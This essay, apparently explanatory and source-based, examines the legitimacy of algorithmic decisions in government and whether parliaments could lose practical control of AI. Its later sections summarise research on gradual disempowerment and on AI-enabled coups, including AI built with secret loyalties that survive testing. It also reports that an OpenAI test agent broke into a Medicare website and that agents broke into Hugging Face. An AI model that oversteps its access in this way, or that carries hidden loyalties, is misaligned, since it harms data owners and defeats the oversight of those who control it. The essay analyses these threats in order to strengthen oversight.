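Machines may also make decisions by fairer procedures. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that privileged people may prefer human officials because they expect the bias to favour them. His argument weakens any simple contrast between accurate machines and fair people, though Danaher doesn't fully accept it, since programmers can build their own biases into a system.

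Estlund himself gives results some weight. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could replace elections with a coin flip, since everyone would have the same zero chance of affecting the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept that, so part of democracy's authority must come from its tendency to make better decisions than chance.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner he privately believes is innocent, because a proper trial has some moral force even when the verdict is wrong. It has that force partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic laws, within limits. He therefore considers the best procedure to be the most reliable one that passes his acceptability test. A procedure that fails the test doesn't qualify, even if it is more accurate.

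### Replies from equality and contestability

Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* considers the claim that democratic equality can itself give people a duty to obey. For example, someone who loses a vote on taxes had as much say as each of the winners, so if she ignores the result because she knows better, she puts her judgment above theirs. If a panel of experts had made the decision instead, she would not have had an equal say.

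A coin toss treats citizens equally because it gives none of them a say. A machine is different because somebody chooses its goal, data and settings, and that person has far more say than other citizens. The objection from equality therefore applies mainly to the people who make those choices.

Being able to contest a decision matters most to the person it affects. A claimant who learns only that the system is right 95 per cent of the time can't show that her case is among the other 5 per cent. If the office tells her that she failed to declare wages in March, she can produce a payslip showing that she was paid in April. A good average record is a reason to use a system, but it can't replace an explanation of the individual decision.

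None of this rules out legitimate decisions by machines. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund stresses that some people can have a right to give orders, but not on the basis of expertise alone. An elected parliament might adopt an algorithm after a public debate, keep the power to withdraw it and give claimants a way to appeal. The algorithm's decisions could then be legitimate because parliament authorised them, and its accuracy could be one of parliament's reasons for doing so. But parliament has to know what it is authorising, which is difficult.

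### How a technical setting can be a political choice

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, and 200 are fraudulent. A system gives each claim a risk score, and the office flags every claim that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 | 120 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 80 |
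| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 490 | 98 |
| Total errors | 530 | 178 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 25% | 55% |

The lower threshold catches 40 more frauds but wrongly flags 392 more people, or 9.8 for each additional fraud caught. It is therefore better only if missing a fraud is more than 9.8 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

If the office picks the most accurate setting, it is still choosing how to weigh the two kinds of error, because accuracy counts a missed fraud as exactly as bad as a wrongful flag. That measure favours the higher threshold, but a system that flagged nobody would make only 200 errors and would also easily beat the lower threshold.

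Putting a price on the errors doesn't avoid it either. If the average fraud costs £3,000 and checking an honest person costs the office £100, the ratio is 30 and the lower threshold costs less overall. If the check also costs that person £400 in late fees and lost working time, the ratio falls to 6 and the higher threshold costs less. Only the £100 appears in the office's accounts, so an agency trying to save money may choose the lower threshold without anyone deciding that claimants' losses don't matter. Pournaras and colleagues note that there is no established science for choosing which goal governments should optimise.

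A better model would reduce the conflict. One that caught 160 frauds and wrongly flagged only 98 people would beat both settings, whatever the ratio. But unless the new model made no mistakes, someone would still have to set its threshold and decide whether catching another ten frauds was worth flagging another 60 people.

If nobody openly decides how to weigh the two errors, a programmer may do so by accident. A common default is to flag a claim when the model puts the chance of fraud above 50 per cent, which treats missing a fraud and flagging an honest claim as equally bad. If missing a fraud is 9.8 times as bad, the office should flag any claim with more than about a 9 per cent chance of fraud, provided the model's estimates are accurate. Few members of parliament would recognise that percentage as a policy on how to treat honest claimants.

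### Letting the agency choose within the law

One answer is that parliament sets the aims and the agency works out the details. When the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Caputo (2025) adds in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that on major questions Congress must be extremely explicit about what it delegates. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in a 2017 article that agencies can use machine learning within such limits, since people still have to specify the system's goal.

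In the fraud example, a law might require the agency to "reduce fraud without undue hardship to honest claimants". Both thresholds fit that wording, so the agency would choose the ratio. It could do so legally, but voters would have little idea that it had made a choice.

Parliament could be more precise and allow at most one wrongful flag for each fraud caught. The higher threshold would pass, with 98 wrongful flags for 120 frauds, and the lower one would fail, with about three wrongful flags for each fraud. But if fraud later halved, the higher threshold would catch about 60 frauds and wrongly flag about 99 people, breaking the rule even though the software hadn't changed. Perhaps the office should accuse fewer people when fraud is rarer, but parliament ought to know that its rule would require this. A minister could instead set the limit in a regulation, which is easier to update and which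 parliament can reject.

Caputo would also require AI to give reasons and consider public comments, as American agencies already must. He suggests that an AI might propose thresholds for testing dangerous AI models, with an accountable person accepting or rejecting them. The same arrangement could work for benefit fraud, as long as the person sees the ratio as well as the recommended setting.

### Showing elected bodies the trade-off

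AI could also help politicians make the choice themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but that relying on them makes decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. His example is the American limit on fine-particle air pollution. Changing it took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. He suggests that AI could reveal the assumptions behind such a decision and let legislators with few resources ask questions about a huge record.

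For benefit fraud, a parliamentary committee could receive the table above, the figure of 9.8 and an estimate of what each kind of error costs claimants. Its members could debate the ratio in public and vote on it. This is the most attractive of the three answers for this example because it gives a political choice to people whom voters can remove.

However, whoever prepares the table can influence the vote. The table would favour the lower threshold if it listed only the money saved, or if it left out a third option, such as phoning flagged claimants before stopping their payments. If an AI prepares the table, politicians may also defer to it. Danaher argues that citizens may likewise defer to AI assistants that explain official algorithms, and that they would depend on whoever designed the assistants.

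Governments also use too many AI systems for a legislature to vote on every setting. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 "high-impact" ones. A legislature might concentrate on systems that can take away people's money or liberty. It would also need to notice changes, since a software update could raise the number of wrongful flags from 98 to 490 without any new law. Caputo proposes a test for when an update changes a system so much that it effectively amends the rule the system applies, and so requires a new public process.

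### Decisions that a machine may never make

Engin and colleagues argue that governments must not delegate some decisions to machines, however good the machines' output is. This "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making these decisions, not just check the output afterwards, because someone has to bear responsibility, and voters or their representatives must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person.

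They accept that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge, but argue that this improves what the system does without providing anyone to answer for it. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because neither can take responsibility.

A minister could answer that she takes responsibility for the algorithm, just as she does for thousands of civil servants she never meets. Engin and colleagues reply that writing the rules in advance isn't the same as deciding a case the rules didn't foresee. Their reply is convincing for a decision to remove a child from a family, but much less so for a benefit that depends only on age and income, where parliament can write nearly the whole decision into law.

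In the fraud example, a flag may fall outside the core if the office merely asks for another payslip. If the office stops payments or accuses someone of fraud, a person would have to decide each case, which means 650 decisions under the lower threshold or 218 under the higher one. At half an hour each, these would take 325 or 109 hours. An office with only 100 hours to spare would probably rush them, and hurried human review has already failed elsewhere.

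On the non-delegable core view, a person should set the ratio because doing so is a moral judgment about the use of coercive power, but the view doesn't determine which threshold is right. Engin and colleagues also require authority to be traceable to the people it represents, so a minister or parliament could set the ratio, but a software supplier could not set it alone. The researchers would also want an institution to monitor the pattern across many cases, because 490 wrongful flags might fall mostly on one group even if each looked reasonable individually.

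### Do citizens accept decisions by AI?

People in the United Kingdom and Japan are sceptical of AI that helps members of parliament decide, and more sceptical of AI that decides for them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, *Parliamentary Affairs*, 2025) analyses online surveys of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan from November 2024. Participants rated both uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

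| Use of AI | Average in the UK | Average in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of the British participants gave the lowest rating to AI that helps members, and nearly four in five gave it to AI that decides. Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study* (2025) describes voters as "open" to AI that helps members, but an average of 2.12 is weak support for that description. The rating was this low even though the first question implied that decisions would improve. The second question mentioned robots, which may have lowered support. The analysis left out about a quarter of the British respondents and a fifth of the Japanese ones because their answers were incomplete, so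 it may underrepresent people who hadn't made up their minds.

Support was higher among people who thought AI was beneficial and lower among those who feared it. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps members, but less favourable to AI that replaces their judgment. In the UK, people on the political right supported both uses more, but in Japan political position made no clear difference.

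Experiments suggest that public support for AI in government depends on how the system is designed and run. Pickering and colleagues describe a British study by Horvath and others, in which people compared AI-based public services with different features. Support was higher for accurate, transparent systems with an accessible way to appeal, and lower when private companies were involved. They also cite research by König in Germany, where people who valued participation in politics were more sceptical of AI and those who judged government by its results were more supportive, much like the division among the philosophers.

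Pickering and colleagues measured support, although they call their two measures "augmentation legitimacy" and "delegation legitimacy". A lawful tax can be legitimate even if most people dislike it. Voters who never claim benefits might like a fraud system with the lower threshold, but its popularity would give the 490 wrongly flagged people no reason to accept it. Estlund's test is whether a justification is acceptable from all qualified points of view, so it doesn't depend on how many people like the result.

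Public opinion still matters, because a parliament that ignores it may be voted out, and widespread distrust can reveal a fault in a system. But governments can raise acceptance without fixing any faults. Pickering and colleagues suggest public information campaigns and pilot programmes to make people more familiar with AI. If a campaign raised the British average from 2.1 to 3.5, a wrongly flagged claimant would be no more likely to find out why the system chose her or get the decision reversed.

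## Could a parliament keep its legal powers and lose practical control?

In principle, a parliament could lose practical control while keeping the right to reject laws, question ministers and cancel computer systems. It might lack the information to use those rights, or the country might be unable to manage without the systems. AI has not clearly brought any parliament to this point, and researchers disagree about whether it ever will.

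If an algorithm's decisions are legitimate because parliament authorised them and can withdraw its consent, that justification fails once parliament can no longer realistically do so.

### Five abilities

Parliamentary government means little unless members can do five things:

- obtain information that doesn't come only from the government or its suppliers;
- compare the government's plan with alternatives;
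- amend the plan or refuse it;
- make officials carry out what parliament decided;
- reverse the decision later at a price the country can bear.

Constitutions mostly protect the power to amend or refuse. The other abilities depend much more on staff, time and money.

A parliament can leave a power unused without losing it. The House of Commons has 40 days to annul most government regulations. It last did so in 1979, mainly because governments usually have a majority there, which has nothing to do with AI. A useful test of practical control is whether a majority that wanted to act could do so.

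### How AI could weaken them

Suppose a benefits agency updates its AI system every week, and a committee takes six months to investigate a fault. By the time the committee reports, the agency has updated the system 26 times and can say that it has already fixed the problem. Courts are no faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) criticises them for dealing with the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without a person approving each step) slowly and after the event. The paper promotes its own scheme for checking an agent's legal authority as it acts, and this criticism helps its case for the scheme. Delays are most dangerous when the harm can't be undone. However, a parliament can set limits that apply to every version of a system, such as a maximum rate of false accusations.

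A parliament will find it harder to compare alternatives if only the government can analyze them. A ministry might predict the effects of a benefit cut with a model trained on confidential tax records. An opposition member who prefers a smaller cut would have no comparable estimate. The US Congress had the same problem with the federal budget, and in 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to make its own estimates. AI could also reduce this disadvantage, since a chatbot can do some of the work of analysts that members can't afford.

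Dependence on a few suppliers makes it harder for a parliament to refuse their terms. A company that runs systems in many departments can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change what the model will do. The US House is already mildly affected, because its version of Copilot won't write criticism of a political party. A parliament can order an agency to leave a supplier, but the agency needs a workable alternative.

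Replacing staff with an AI system is hard to reverse once the staff are gone. Suppose 500 clerks at an agency each decide 20 benefit claims a week, or 10,000 in total. An AI system takes over, and the agency keeps only 50 clerks, who can decide 1,000 claims a week. If parliament then bans the system and the agency needs six months to train replacements, about 234,000 claims will pile up. Parliament would still have the legal power to ban the system, but few members would vote for a ban that caused such a backlog.

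Enforcement depends partly on people who can refuse an unlawful order. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Members got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A machine would carry out such orders fully unless somebody had designed it not to.

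### A loss of control that nobody plans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the state without a coup or a rebellion by machines. They say states serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

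Kulveit and colleagues think AI profits could affect governments in a similar way to oil revenue, their closest historical comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. AI has to become a better choice than people for nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines replaced people only at particular tasks. Companies and countries that hold back from using AI have to lose out to those that don't. The economy, culture and the state also have to fail to correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, but this would make citizens dependent on the state at a time when it no longer needed them.

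The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still has one. Pensioners in most democracies pay less tax than workers, yet parties court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while somebody enforces the result, which has always required many people's cooperation. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend more on the security forces than on tax revenue.

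*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in AI development, or a public reaction against it, would give institutions time to adapt. The objection is stronger against the largest claim, that the process could end in human extinction, than against the narrower worry about parliaments, because a parliament could lose control of a benefits system with today's AI.

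### A loss of control that somebody plans

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, is about people deliberately using AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed many soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to resist, but sufficiently capable AI could replace them.

The report describes three ways this could become possible. A head of government could deploy military and administrative AI that is openly loyal to him alone. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that survives testing and remains after the army adopts it. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

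All three depend on AI that at least matches the best human experts in these fields. The first two also require governments to give it control of important systems, such as weapons. The AI doesn't need aims of its own, so perfect obedience to its operator would increase the danger. The authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for secret loyalties and sharing powerful systems among several institutions.

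A leader who seized power in this way might well keep parliament open. The Roman Senate went on meeting under Augustus and formally granted him many of his powers.

Gradual disempowerment and a coup require partly different defences. Keeping people in public administration, even when machines are cheaper, helps against a loss of control that nobody plans. To guard against a coup, parliament needs to know who can give orders to military AI and who can change it. A central office with the power to enforce AI rules could help against gradual disempowerment, but anyone planning a coup would gain a lot by controlling it.

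### Why parliaments might keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control, and call it a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Organisations need time to change how they work, and they are usually careful where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi also criticise sweeping forecasts in which AI dissolves human institutions.

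*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Change that starts slowly can still speed up later. A single office can also change quickly while the economy as a whole changes slowly. Robodebt, for example, quickly transformed one department's work using only simple arithmetic.

Parliaments can take more confidence from their record of overseeing institutions that most members couldn't run themselves. Few members of the English parliament could have commanded an army in 1689, but parliament made it unlawful to keep an army in peacetime without its consent, and it passed the law on military discipline for only a short period at a time. The modern British equivalent of that law still expires unless parliament renews it. Most members of parliaments today couldn't operate a central bank's economic models, but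 they can see whether prices are rising, and parliaments can summon the bank's governor and change its legal mandate.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that delegation to experts works because a legislature can monitor them, assess their performance and take back their powers. He thinks this could fail if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers. Such a system would understand parliament much better than parliament understood the system. Checks that normally work separately could then fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to judge what the system is doing.

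A parliament could lose practical control well before AI becomes superhuman, simply because institutions buy the same product. If a parliament, a court and an auditor all ask one AI to explain a system, they can share its mistakes, just as voters who rely on one chatbot can.

### What would count as evidence

Both sides expect governments to use much more AI, so a rise in the number of systems isn't evidence for either. We can learn more from what happens when a parliament tries to use its powers.

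| Ability | Evidence that parliaments are losing control | Evidence that they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Members hear about failures only when the supplier reports them | Auditors and committees find failures themselves |
| Compare alternatives | Only the ministry can estimate the effect of a different plan | Parliament's own estimates lead to changes in bills |
| Amend or refuse | Members accept a system because rejecting it would stop a service | Members reject systems and the services continue |
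| Enforce | Agencies keep using a system after parliament tells them to stop | Agencies stop by the deadline |
| Reverse | Leaving a supplier becomes more expensive with each contract | Agencies change suppliers or return to manual work when they need to |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as the complexity of legislation and the share of economic output that AI earns. They note that American workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. If that share stayed about the same while AI became far more capable, their theory would look much weaker. The theory would gain support if the share fell steeply and governments then paid less attention to voters.

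### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that a state agency developed with Microsoft for the government's public services website.

A minister in a parliamentary system has to answer questions and can lose office. Software can produce answers, but dismissing it punishes nobody. The president's decree, however, made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so in law parliament still had a person to question, and the title of minister was largely symbolic.

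Getting information was a bigger problem. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight or how it would prevent manipulation of the system. Parliament could learn more from a procurement tool that recorded every score and every change to its criteria than from a corrupt official. Without those records, members couldn't check Rama's claims about corruption. Three months later, a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. When software is put in charge of contracts, people still write the tenders, buy the software and choose its settings.

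Rama also announced that Diella would have 83 "children", one AI assistant for each member of parliament from his party, to follow debates and suggest replies. If the government supplies the assistants, the ruling party's members could be using government software to judge government plans, which would weaken their ability to compare alternatives. Parliament could avoid this by buying its own assistants and offering them to the opposition as well.

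### Australia and the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

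OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but AI contributed little to the nine-day wait after the email.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* adds that the companies could decide whether to tell the authorities. Kwon said that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions". Parliament therefore did badly on the test of independent information, and so did the government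 it was supposed to oversee.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but have little power to compel someone who stays abroad. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that a Senate committee had already complained in 2024 of technology companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions.

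Once parliament knew about the breach, its ordinary powers worked fairly well. The committee sent the Prime Minister early recommendations on 12 October, and on 10 November the government announced mandatory rules for the most advanced AI companies, with a regulator to enforce them. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which is how the public learned about the nine days. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes a final report with 46 recommendations, including independent evaluation of AI models and a standing parliamentary committee on AI.

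None of this had become law by early December, so the power to enforce remains untested. OpenAI told the committee that it now monitors its training in real time and had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is a large improvement on 83 days, but the company could still choose to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for Australia to approve data centres whose computing power they plan to buy, which gives the government some leverage over them but also a reason not to drive them away.

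### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies in 2023.

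Congress kept its legal powers. It could still pass a law to replace the accord, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But because the president made the accord without legislation, members had no bill to amend or reject. They also couldn't make the companies keep promises that weren't legally binding. The companies could leave the accord, and a later president could ignore it.

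How much Congress knows will depend on who sees the auditors' reports. If only the companies and the White House receive them, the executive will know much more than Congress. Earlier in September, members of a Senate subcommittee had to write to OpenAI for answers about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a US technology company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. A bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, but according to LBC, there is generally no system for such reporting yet.

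The accord is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because Congress could have acted and didn't. It may have been useful as a quick first step, since laws take longer. The danger is that a voluntary arrangement reduces the pressure to legislate, while the companies and the executive branch get used to settling matters between themselves.

### Remedies

Many parliaments already have their own sources of technology advice. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) records that Britain's parliament has had an office for science and technology since 1989 and that Austria's commissions reports from an outside institute. This advice helps members compare a government's plan with alternatives, but the offices that provide it are easy to abolish. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. A budget fixed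 for several years would offer some protection. Opposition members should also be able to commission work, because a majority rarely wants an expert report on its own government's mistakes.

Access to models and data would help parliament get the information it needs. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. It also wants the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, to see some new models early, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. These measures would mainly inform the executive. Parliament's auditors need their own right to run government systems on test cases and change the settings, so that members could see, for example, the effect of a different fraud threshold. Auditors already handle confidential tax records, so secrecy isn't a good reason to refuse them.

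Getting information from companies can conflict with enforcing rules against them. The committee recommends that regulators not be able to penalise a company using information it had to report, although they could still investigate independently. This would make companies more willing to admit breaches, but it might let some avoid fines they deserve.

If an agency's permission to use an AI system expired after five years, the government would have to ask parliament to renew it, much as it has long had to do with the law on military discipline. Renewal can become a formality, especially when there are many systems. American agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025. If Congress had to renew each one every five years, it would consider an average of 89 a year, or nearly two a week. Limiting full votes to the systems that can do the most harm would leave time for an independent evaluation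 before each vote.

An expiry date gives a parliament little practical control over an AI system if a public service can't run without it. When criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service in 2021, hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took months. A parliament that switched off an essential AI system without preparation could cause similar disruption. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, favours such preparation over emergency restrictions on AI, but acknowledges governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

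The benefits agency with 50 remaining clerks could keep another 150 trained staff in other jobs and recall them when necessary. Together they could decide 4,000 claims a week, enough to prioritise people with no other income. The agency would have to pay for regular practice, and its contract would have to let it take its data to another supplier. Parliament could require it to work without the AI system for a few days each year and publish how many claims it decided. Members would then know roughly how much switching the system off would slow decisions before they had to vote on it.
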